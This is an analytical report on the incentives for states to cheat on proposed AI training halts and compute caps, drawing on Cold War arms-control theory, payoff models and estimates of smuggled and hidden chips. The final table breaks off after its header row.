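# Cheating payoffs and breakout incentives under AI training bans and compute caps

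## What a training halt and a compute cap forbid, and how each can be broken

A training halt and a compute cap are two kinds of international agreement that researchers have proposed for slowing AI development. Under a training halt, no party trains models more capable than the best that already exist. Under a compute cap, the parties may keep training, but only up to a stated amount of computation or number of chips. Most proposals centre on the United States and China, which do not trust each other. Before signing, each would want to know how much the other could gain by cheating and how likely the other would be to get away with it.

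As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement halts AI training or caps the compute used for it. There are only proposals, and one of the most detailed is Plan A, written by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

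### Compute, FLOP and chips

To train a model, developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity called inference. Both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, which for recent models is at least 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

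Models improve through more compute, better algorithms and better data, and an agreement could in principle limit any of these. Compute is the easiest to police because training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from very few factories, whereas a researcher can carry an algorithm out of a building in her head. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track chips. Inspectors can count the chips in data centres, which could begin at once, or manufacturers can build in a mechanism that lets a chip attest its location remotely.

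Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest site by this measure in Epoch AI's running survey, *Data Centers*, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

An agreement may state its limit in FLOP, but inspectors see chips, so they need to convert between the two. Training compute equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs in a day, times the number of days. In Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would deliver about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which works out to roughly 10^20 FLOP per chip per day. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 9,000 chip-days, which could mean 100 chips for three months or 1,000 chips for nine days. Real runs may get about a third of that output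 from each chip, so these times are close to the minimum. Even so, Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in under an hour.

### The MIRI draft, Plan A and Plan S

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing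 AI models.

The draft also requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. At the rate worked out above, 16 chips would have to run without interruption for about a year and a half to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is poorly suited to breaking the training limit, unless someone links many of them.

The MIRI text is meant to halt training, but it takes the form of a very low cap, 10^24 FLOP. Some models released before the draft had already used more compute than that. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revise it. If negotiators raised it a thousandfold, the same clauses would describe a permissive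 cap, so a halt and a cap differ only in degree.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP today would then fit under the 10^24 limit in about fifteen months. To keep the halt from allowing more capable models each year, the draft also restricts some research, chiefly research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

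Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains the mechanism. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate the existing chips, which the group thinks is possible for 98.5 per cent of them, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. After that, companies keep training under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, with a long pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

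Plan A restrains algorithmic progress most. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the group's supplements, calls for the two governments to directly limit how fast companies may improve their algorithms, and for nearly all research to be published immediately, so that no company gains much from its own discoveries. Compute, meanwhile, keeps growing, and most of the permitted improvement comes from larger training runs. Kokotajlo's reason is that a government can destroy chips, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Under the plan, each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. Plan A is an unusual kind of cap because its limit changes over time and isn't defined by a single FLOP figure.

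The scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029, with no large-scale AI research while the inspection system is still being built. A lasting version of this halt is the group's Plan S, or "shut it all down", a ban on compute-intensive AI research and development that the supplement compares to the MIRI proposal. Inspectors enforcing Plan S would need declarations of compute and physical access to the sites, but they wouldn't need to see anyone's algorithms, because there would be no legal training runs to examine. The group prefers a version in which the world stops making frontier models more capable, takes several years to plan, and then resumes, according to a passage from the scenario quoted in *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest. The group has some sympathy for Plan S but fears that even a well-run version could collapse within a decade or so. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers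 Plan S. In remarks reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that Plan A would work as written and thinks Plan S "has a shot".

### Hidden chips, small excesses and open dashes

A government could break one of these agreements in several ways, which differ in what they require and how visible they are.

Covert training is forbidden training that a party hides from the others, usually on chips it never declared. Kokotajlo's group described a case in which the Chinese government smuggles chips into a site beneath a hydroelectric power station and trains there for years. Every agreement that relies on counting chips is vulnerable to this, because no count is complete, and the number of uncounted chips determines the size of the hidden project. A state can also train covertly on declared chips by disguising a forbidden run as something else. In Kokotajlo's example,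 the work looks like harmless safety research to a government auditor, and only an expert would recognise it as training a far more capable model.

Another kind of violation is a small excess, in which a party trains openly, or nearly so, and goes somewhat past the limit. It might train with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP where the limit is 10^24, or report one large run as two small ones. The AI Futures Project's supplement describes a run that a company argues is allowed, though it "is really pushing the boundaries". Such a run has to pass as legal training. Plan A leaves the most room for this, because large runs are routine there and the rules depend on disputable judgements about which algorithms are dangerous. The MIRI draft allows monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and one of these might overshoot. Under Plan S only small-scale work is legal, so a developer would have to argue over what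 "compute-intensive" means. One small excess gains little, but the violations can escalate if each goes unanswered and the next is larger.

In an open dash, a party stops hiding and uses its declared data centres for forbidden training, trying to finish before anyone can stop it. This is one form of breakout, a rush past the agreed limit to gain a decisive lead. How much it can achieve depends on the compute overhang, the capacity that exists under the agreement but that the agreement forbids using for capability research. All three proposals leave some overhang because they let people keep using existing models, and the chips that serve users can be switched to training. A harsher version of Plan S would destroy many of the chips and the factories that make them, leaving little compute for a dash.

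Plan A leaves by far the most for a violator to use. In the interview, Kokotajlo supposes that a country is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033, after several more years of building data centres, the same country might be one month away. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, calls this problem "dry tinder" in the title of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He would rather reverse the plan's priorities, holding compute down and letting software improve, because a country that broke such a deal would still need time to build the data centres. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable alternative. Both versions are caps, but they create incentives for different violations.

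| Agreement | Covert training on hidden chips | Small excess over the limit | Open dash on declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Possible with chips the count missed | Possible, mainly in monitored runs near 10^24 FLOP | Possible with chips that serve existing models |
| Plan A | Possible with the roughly 1.5 per cent of existing chips not located | Easiest here: large legal runs, disputable rules | Possible, and stronger each year as data centres grow |
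| Plan S | Possible with chips the count missed | Little room: only small-scale work is legal | Possible unless the parties also destroy chips |

### The choice each state faces

Whether any of these violations tempts a government depends on how it ranks four outcomes. The compliance payoff, C, is what a party expects if everyone keeps the agreement. The cheating payoff, T, is what it expects if it violates the agreement and nobody answers in time. The fallback payoff, R, is what it expects if the agreement collapses into an open race. The last is S, what a party expects when it keeps the agreement and only its rival advances. (This S has nothing to do with Plan S, and readers who know the textbook version of the game should note that R here stands for the race, not for the reward of cooperating.)

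In the table below, the first letter in each cell is the payoff to state 1 and the second the payoff to state 2.

| | State 2 keeps the agreement | State 2 violates it |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps the agreement** | C, C | S, T |
| **State 1 violates it** | T, S | R, R |

Suppose both governments rank the outcomes T > C > R > S. Cheating while the other side complies (T) comes first because sole possession of much stronger AI could bring lasting military and economic superiority. Mutual compliance (C) beats a race (R) because a race exposes both sides to accidents, loss of control over their own AI models, and war. Complying while the other side cheats (S) comes last because a state that is racing at least has a chance of keeping up.

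If state 2 keeps the agreement, state 1 gets T by cheating and C by complying. If state 2 cheats, state 1 gets R by cheating and S by complying. State 1 does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true of state 2. Both therefore cheat and get R, though both would have preferred C. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither government wants to dominate the other, because a state that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too to avoid S.

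The ranking is an assumption, and the position of T is the doubtful part. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, which would kill the cheat too. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful breakout is worth 100, mutual compliance 60 and a catastrophe 0, and let q be the chance that the breakout ends in catastrophe. Then T = 100 × (1 − q), which exceeds C only when q is below 40 per cent. A government that puts q above that has no reason to cheat on a rival it expects to comply. It may still cheat out of fear if it thinks the rival is less worried and if it still ranks R above S itself. Game theorists call this milder problem a stag hunt, and reassurance can solve it. But a government cannot see its rival's estimate of q, so a prudent one will plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

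A halt and a cap can share this ranking but differ in how strong the temptation to cheat is, because the gaps between the payoffs differ. Under a halt, the rival makes no progress, so a hidden project of a given size gains more on it. Under a cap that lets compute grow, the rival keeps advancing, and both sides also have more chips to use if they openly break the agreement and race ahead. Monitoring leaves T unchanged but gives the violator some chance of getting R instead.

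## What arms control theory says about strict and partial limits

Cold War strategists disagreed about whether a complete ban or a partial limit on nuclear weapons gives a state more reason to cheat. They differed largely over how a cheater's hidden force would compare with what the other side still had or could quickly rebuild.

### Hidden missiles beside legal ones

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House on science, argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that inspectors would need less certainty about small hidden forces if the United States and the Soviet Union each kept an agreed number of missiles than if both abolished them. Each side's missiles would have to be protected well enough that some would survive any attack and strike back. A government can tolerate the possibility that its rival has hidden 20 extra missiles if it has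 200 of its own in concrete silos, but not if it has none.

Wiesner's worked example gives each side 200 missiles in hardened silos. He estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 missiles to have a 90 per cent chance of cutting the other side's force to 10. The attacker would already have 200 legal missiles, so it would have to build and hide 800 more, which Wiesner thought even a modest inspection effort would detect. He also warned that such estimates depend heavily on missile accuracy, which is hard to know.

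Let L be the number of weapons each side may legally keep, H the largest number that inspectors might miss, and k the ratio of superiority an attacker needs. A cheater could have up to L + H weapons against the other side's L, so the agreement is safe if L + H < kL, or equivalently if L > H / (k − 1). In Wiesner's example k is 5, so each side's legal force must be more than a quarter of what inspectors might miss.

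| Weapons inspectors might miss (H) | Legal force each side must exceed (L), if k = 5 |
|---|---|
| 800 | 200 |
| 500 | 125 |
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

The middle rows use Wiesner's estimate that investigators with only physical evidence of past production might be wrong about a nuclear stockpile by 50 to 500 large weapons. The formula overstates how safe small forces are, because an attack that leaves 10 survivors out of 200 would, at the same rate, leave less than one out of 13. The bottom row matters most, because it shows that a legal force of zero is safe only if inspectors miss nothing.

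Arms control specialists call the relation between disarmament and the inspection it requires the Wiesner curve, although Wiesner stated it in words and drew no graph. The need for inspection grows as countries disarm, and it grows fastest as their arsenals approach zero. *Strategy and arms control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is the other standard source for the idea. It argues that a few hidden weapons matter little when arsenals are large but a great deal when no other weapons exist. This reasoning reached policy within a decade. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time magazine, traces the missile talks that President Johnson proposed and President Nixon carried out to this idea. The permitted total was to be so high that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm it.

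The curve also offered a way to break a diplomatic deadlock. In 1946, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification*, the United States wanted working controls in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and discuss control afterwards, because it regarded inspecting a country that was still armed as espionage. Wiesner's scheme would start with little inspection and large forces, perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons on each side, and then reduce the forces as inspection improved.

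### What the curve leaves out

Wiesner assumed that big violations are easier to find than small ones. He pointed out that inspectors don't have to find every hidden missile, only to have a good chance of finding at least one if many exist. For illustration, if each hidden missile had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one of five and a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of fifty. This reasoning holds only if the missiles are scattered and the discoveries are independent. A covert data centre is much more like fifty missiles stored in one warehouse, where inspectors have only one site to find.

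Wiesner also gave reasons why a complete ban might be easier to police. Inspections of different weapons reinforce one another, and countries that have disarmed have fewer military secrets to protect from inspectors. Partial measures can require elaborate monitoring. Negotiators had by then spent two years on how to detect small underground nuclear tests, but Wiesner thought a comprehensive disarmament agreement would probably not need a system for detecting them. Plan S has a similar advantage over Plan A because it would allow no large training runs for inspectors to judge. A stricter agreement can therefore require more assurance but also make that assurance easier to get.

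The Stimson Center (1997), a Washington think tank, concluded that no inspection system can confirm that every state has eliminated every weapon. Governments therefore have to judge whether they can accept the remaining risk. Seymour Melman, who studied inspection for disarmament, thought perfect reliability was neither attainable nor necessary. More inspection may not bring more trust. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers, one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount, but when asked whom they needed to watch more closely in future, nearly all the students picked the one they had been watching, since that worker might have performed only because of the supervision. The experiment involved students rather than governments, but it is a reason to doubt that confidence rises smoothly with the number of inspectors.

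A training halt corresponds only partly to the zero end of Wiesner's curve. Under the MIRI draft, both sides keep the models they have already trained, so the halt leaves them roughly where they were, as a freeze on missile numbers would. Legal progress falls to zero, so the relevant ratio is hidden training to legal training.

Large legal data centres would multiply the value of a small secret AI effort, whereas Wiesner expected large legal forces to dilute it. A hidden missile adds only one missile to the cheater's force, but a cheater can copy the weights from a hidden training run onto every chip it owns, including the declared ones once it no longer cares about discovery.

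### Deep agreements need stronger enforcement

Wiesner asked how much a violation would change the military balance. Political scientists later put the question in terms of incentives. The best-known statement is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), which measures an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

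A treaty's depth is how much it changes what a government would otherwise do, so a total ban on something that nobody wants to do is strict but shallow. The MIRI draft is deep for a government that would otherwise keep racing, but shallow for one so worried about superintelligence that it would stop anyway.

The model uses tariffs as its example. Two countries both gain if they both cut tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat. As the agreed cut grows, the benefit of the agreement rises, but the gain from breaking it rises faster. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the agreement for some number of periods. Starting from tariffs of 100 per cent, a cut of 5 per cent needs the threat of a two-period suspension. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

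The logic carries over to the payoffs introduced earlier, if T, C and R now stand for what a party gets in a single period. By cheating once, it gains T − C. In each period of punishment it then loses C − R, because the agreement has collapsed into a race. Future losses count for less than present gains, so each is multiplied by a discount factor d once for every period of delay. Cheating doesn't pay if

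T − C ≤ (d + d² + … + dⁿ) × (C − R)

where n is the number of periods the punishment lasts. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95. A two-period punishment then outweighs a gain of up to 1.85 times the loss per period, and a permanent one outweighs a gain of up to 19 times. Beyond that no suspension is long enough, and a treaty that tempts its parties more strongly will fail unless they find some harsher penalty.

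States mostly comply with their treaties, and few treaties have much enforcement behind them, but this is weak evidence that states would comply with a treaty that required large changes in their behavior. Downs and colleagues compare the record to a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after the board cuts their rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to be broken. Downs and colleagues argue that many Cold War arms agreements barely changed what either side was planning to do.

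Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the leading figures in what their critics call the managerial school, held that states rarely set out to break their commitments. They attributed violations to ambiguous wording, governments that lack the capacity to comply, and social and economic changes that nobody controls. They therefore favoured clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They considered punishment burdensome and thought it may set off a cycle of retaliation that does more damage than the original breach. For the rare state that does plan to cheat, they relied on transparency, because "the high probability of discovery reduces the expected benefits" even if no sanctions follow.

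Their account explains some violations of an AI agreement well. If a company under Plan A trains a model that arguably exceeds the limit, a badly drafted rule may well be the cause, and a technical committee could settle the matter. The account is less useful for a secret data centre under a dam, which would be a deliberate violation. Discovery also reduces the benefits of cheating only if somebody acts on it, a problem that the strategist Fred Iklé had raised in 1961.

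The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Downs and colleagues point to world trade, where governments agreed to stronger penalties as they removed more barriers. But they also have to explain the large arms reductions around the end of the Cold War, which went ahead without strong enforcement. They suggest that these cuts were smaller departures from what would have happened anyway than they seem, because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. That may be right, but it also shows how easily a defender of the theory can reclassify a case that doesn't fit.

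For AI, the equation's weakest assumption is that the cheated party gets another turn, in which it can still impose R. If one violation brings lasting superiority, the cheater collects T in every later period and is never punished. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the related point that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A race that might end in a durable AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. When a violation could lead to such a monopoly, the threat of suspending the agreement afterwards would deter little, and the other side has to stop the violation before it is complete.

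### The race to rearm

The argument about abolishing nuclear weapons addresses this timing problem. Nobody has tested it on the major powers, and there is little sign that anybody will soon. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without consensus, and that the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia has expired.

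Almost fifty years after his book with Halperin, Schelling argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) that abolishing nuclear weapons would not remove the ability to make them. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that has already made them might need a few weeks or less. He therefore thought the important measure was how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought that any responsible government would secretly keep some fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires) and assume that others had done the same.

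Schelling worried mainly about a crisis between disarmed powers. As soon as war looked likely, each would expect the others to start rebuilding. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or demand that they stop and admit inspectors. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of targets. "It would be a nervous world," he concluded. He listed an essay by the political scientist Charles Glaser among the few earlier exceptions to the enthusiasm for abolishing nuclear weapons. The essay discusses the "instability of small numbers", which means that a handful of weapons can be decisive when the other side has few or none.

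A crisis can lead governments to rearm even in the stag hunt described earlier, where each prefers to stay disarmed if the other does. For illustration, let C be 60, T 50, R 20 and S 0, and let p be the probability a government assigns to its rival already rearming. Staying disarmed is worth 60(1 − p), and rearming is worth 50(1 − p) + 20p. Rearming becomes the better choice once p exceeds one third, a level of suspicion that a serious crisis could easily produce.

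Now let each side keep a small legal arsenal, so that a rival's violation no longer leaves it helpless and S rises to 15. If nothing else changes, p has to exceed two thirds before either government wants to move. This is Wiesner's argument again, applied to fear instead of greed. (Something else would change, of course: the retained weapons might go off by accident or in a war, which is why people want to abolish them.)

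In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009) identifies two premises in Schelling's case: inspectors cannot verify abolition, and governments in a major crisis would find the bomb irresistible. Schelling's scenario also depends on the first few bombs being enough to disarm or coerce everyone else. But if a government can hide its plutonium in a refrigerator, an attacker with two or three bombs can't be confident of destroying it all, so winning the race is worth much less.

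### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell had based a plan for nuclear abolition on that weakness of a first strike. He proposed that countries give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to make them again. If one cheated, the others would rebuild, and the cheater would again face nuclear-armed rivals. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Schell argued that the agreement would need no world police force because each nation would know that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". Analysts later used the term "virtual arsenals" for forces that consist of materials and skills but no assembled weapons.

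Reviewers criticized Schell's plan from opposite sides. The New York Review's critic thought Schell had no answer to the practical question of how to reach agreement. Roy McFarlane (1984), in a review of *The Abolition*, objected that the plan only continued the policy of deterrence. He was right, but Schell's supporters could reasonably call that a strength. The idea had a precedent in Wiesner's essay, which proposed leaving surplus weapons in internationally supervised depots at first, so that their owners could take them back if a hidden arsenal appeared. Even Schelling allowed that former nuclear powers might deter one another by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. He also suggested that in a crisis they might agree to rebuild small deterrent forces together, under the inspectors already in place.

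Whether the threat to rebuild deters cheating depends on how long each side needs to build weapons. Breakout time here is the time from the start of the violation until the cheater has enough weapons to make its advantage permanent. The response window is breakout time minus the time the rival needs to produce its first usable weapons. The rival must detect the violation within that window. The numbers below are invented.

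| Case | Cheater's breakout time | Rival's time to rebuild | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their weapons plants | 16 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Both dismantle their plants | 80 weeks | 52 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Both agree to dismantle, but the cheater hides a plant | 16 weeks | 52 weeks | None |

Dismantling the plants gives everyone more time, as long as everyone does it. If one side hides a plant, the honest side has given up its only means of responding, and even detection on the first day comes 36 weeks too late. Keeping the capacity to rebuild protects against that case, but it also lets any party rearm quickly, which worried Schelling. Schell's plan therefore assumes that each side's rebuilding capacity is roughly equal and would survive an attack by whichever side rearmed first.

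The argument for virtual arsenals also assumes that a state can safely be the second to rearm. With nuclear weapons it often can, since a state does not need as many bombs as its enemy to deter an attack. In an AI agreement, chips that a government keeps for permitted uses could serve as a virtual arsenal, because it could return them to training if its rival cheated. But a government that restarts training six months after its rival may stay six months behind, and the gap could widen if the rival's models are speeding up its research. Retained chips remove the payoff from cheating only if the government that kept them can catch up, or can stop the cheater by other means, before the lead becomes decisive.

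### How strictness changes the value and the speed of a violation

A stricter agreement can therefore raise the value of a violation, a concern shared by Wiesner and by Downs and colleagues. The less the honest party has or is allowed to build, the further ahead a given hidden effort puts the cheater. In the payoff table, T rises and S may fall, so a government has more to gain from cheating and may have more to lose from complying alone.

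A stricter limit can also make a violation take longer, because a cheater who starts with less has more to build before its lead is decisive. This delay helps only if it is longer than the extra time the honest side would need to respond, and it can disappear entirely if the cheater secretly kept some of what it was supposed to give up.

The size of each effect depends on what the agreement restricts. Removing chips and closing chip factories could add years to the time a breakout takes. If a halt forbids training but leaves every chip in place, a successful violation becomes more valuable without becoming much slower.

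## Estimating what secret training gains when the rival has stopped or slowed

A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to readers' comments on Plan A, wrote that a covert project with about 100,000 chips would gain little geopolitical advantage under that plan but might gain one under a shutdown. One reader had proposed the harsher version of Plan S, which destroys chips and chip factories. The writer imagined that world in 2040, when talks about restarting AI development are dragging on and a covert project has spent the decade making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years after that. The writer added that it wasn't obvious which plan a covert project would threaten more.

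### The same chips beside a busy, a slowed and a halted industry

Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of AI progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. Quadrupling the compute then only doubles the speed. Let 1 stand for all the research compute in use before the agreement, and call the progress it produced full speed. A cheater hides chips worth 0.01, or 1 per cent of that compute. If legal research continues with compute L, and the hidden chips simply add to it, cheating raises the speed by

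√(L + 0.01) − √L

If legal research runs at full scale (L = 1), the hidden chips add 0.5 per cent to full speed. If the agreement cuts legal research to a tenth (L = 0.1), they raise the speed from 31.6 to 33.2 per cent of full speed, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. Under a halt (L = 0), they raise it from zero to 10 per cent, which is twenty times the gain when legal research runs at full scale.

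This result depends entirely on diminishing returns. A few chips add much more speed in an idle field than in one where a great deal of research is already under way. If speed were proportional to compute, the hidden chips would add 1 point in every case, with or without the halt.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, also uses the square root of compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought reports that the AI Futures Project's own figure is that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI models rapidly improve AI) about five times faster. That implies raising compute to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, so returns diminish more slowly.

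| Legal research compute | Gain if speed follows the square root | Gain with a power of 0.7 | Gain if speed is proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1 point |
| One tenth | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1 point |
| None | 10 points | 4 points | 1 point |

With an exponent of 0.7, a halt multiplies the gain by about six instead of twenty. Neither exponent has been measured, since Gan assumes the square root and 0.7 is a judgement about an event that hasn't happened.

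### Hidden chips have to work alone

The formula treats hidden and legal chips as one pool, which describes a small excess in a declared data centre reasonably well but a covert project poorly. A covert project can't add its chips to a training run in an audited building without a good chance that the auditors will notice, so it has to train its own models with its own staff. With 1 per cent of the old research compute, it moves at 10 per cent of full speed, whatever the legal industry is doing.

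The hidden project gains an advantage only if it progresses faster than the legal ones. It moves at 10 per cent of full speed, so it falls further behind each year both against an industry at full scale and against one cut to a tenth, which still moves at 32 per cent. It pulls ahead only under the halt, by the equivalent of one year of full-speed progress every ten years. Under a loose cap, a government that runs a covert project ends up with a secret model worse than the ones its own companies sell.

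A small amount of legal research removes most of the advantage that a halt gives to a cheater. If both sides use their chips equally well, the hidden project gains on the legal projects only if they use less research compute than it does. Similarly, in Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models. The leader can stay ahead by putting 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. Gan's follower is an entire national programme, and a covert project would presumably be slower still.

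This protection depends on how fast legal research moves, and an agreement can slow research by means other than limiting compute. Plan A restrains algorithms and capability more than compute. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the covert project advances, the project can catch up and pass it. During the long pause that Plan A schedules for the mid-2030s, the ceiling doesn't rise at all, and the legal companies are in the same position as under a halt. The covert project may not have to catch up, because a government could copy the weights of the best legal model and start from there, using algorithms that the agreement forbids.

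A pause at a high level of capability may also make each hidden chip more productive. Gan assumes that the same amount of research compute yields ten times as much progress once AI models surpass human scientists in every field as it does when they first automate machine-learning engineering. On that assumption, a project with 1 per cent of the old research compute and a copy of the better model would move about as fast as the whole industry did at the earlier stage. An earlier pause would leave the cheater with weaker AI researchers. The AI Futures Project relies on better inspection technology to rule out covert projects by the end of its pause.

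### How many chips a state could hide

The 1 per cent in the example is within the range the AI Futures Project considers realistic. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that the United States carries out the plan's policies well. *Introducing Plan A* describes how investigators would find the rest. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power stations produce, and investigators would trace most of the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

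In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the group assumes the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is a third of the group's median estimate of what China could divert, which doesn't account for detection. The covert project has to survive for more than a decade, and large stockpiles are easier to find than small ones, so the projects that survive would probably be smaller than the average diversion. Both numbers fall within the group's range of 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, assuming 200 million worldwide. A member of MIRI's technical governance team has guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 chips would escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, but stressed that nobody knows.

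Smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips people can move unnoticed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

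Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with the chips reported in indictments and news investigations as diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The analysts adjusted the total down because some allegations may be false or some chips may never have arrived, and up because most smuggling probably goes undetected, which gave 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000. The final estimate averages the two, with more weight on the first.

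The most important input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI's central value is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate, and Epoch AI's second approach borrows the Center's method.

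Trade records show far fewer chips than the several hundred thousand in modelled estimates. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 450 chips. However, C4ADS was trying to identify smuggling routes and did not set out to count every chip.

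Smuggled chips also aren't necessarily available for covert training. The smugglers hid them from American officials, but many probably now sit in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors with access to the building could count them. Still, a government could start a covert project by collecting such chips, and the manufacturer's customer records wouldn't lead inspectors to them, because the records name a front company as the buyer.

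The size of a hidden project estimated as a percentage of compute depends on which total is used. *Introducing Plan A* first applies its 1.5 per cent to all existing chips and later to the chips of the country that cheats. If that country were China, the hidden project would be roughly a tenth as large on the second basis. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent of its chips would have been about 0.14 per cent of the world's. The total also changes over time. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, the 660,000 smuggled by 2025 would have shrunk from 3 per cent of the total to 0.33 per cent. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025.

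The AI Futures Project says about half of the 200 million chips would be used for AI research and development. If we take those 100 million as full scale and apply the square-root rule, the estimates give the following speeds.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Share of research compute | Speed under a halt, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
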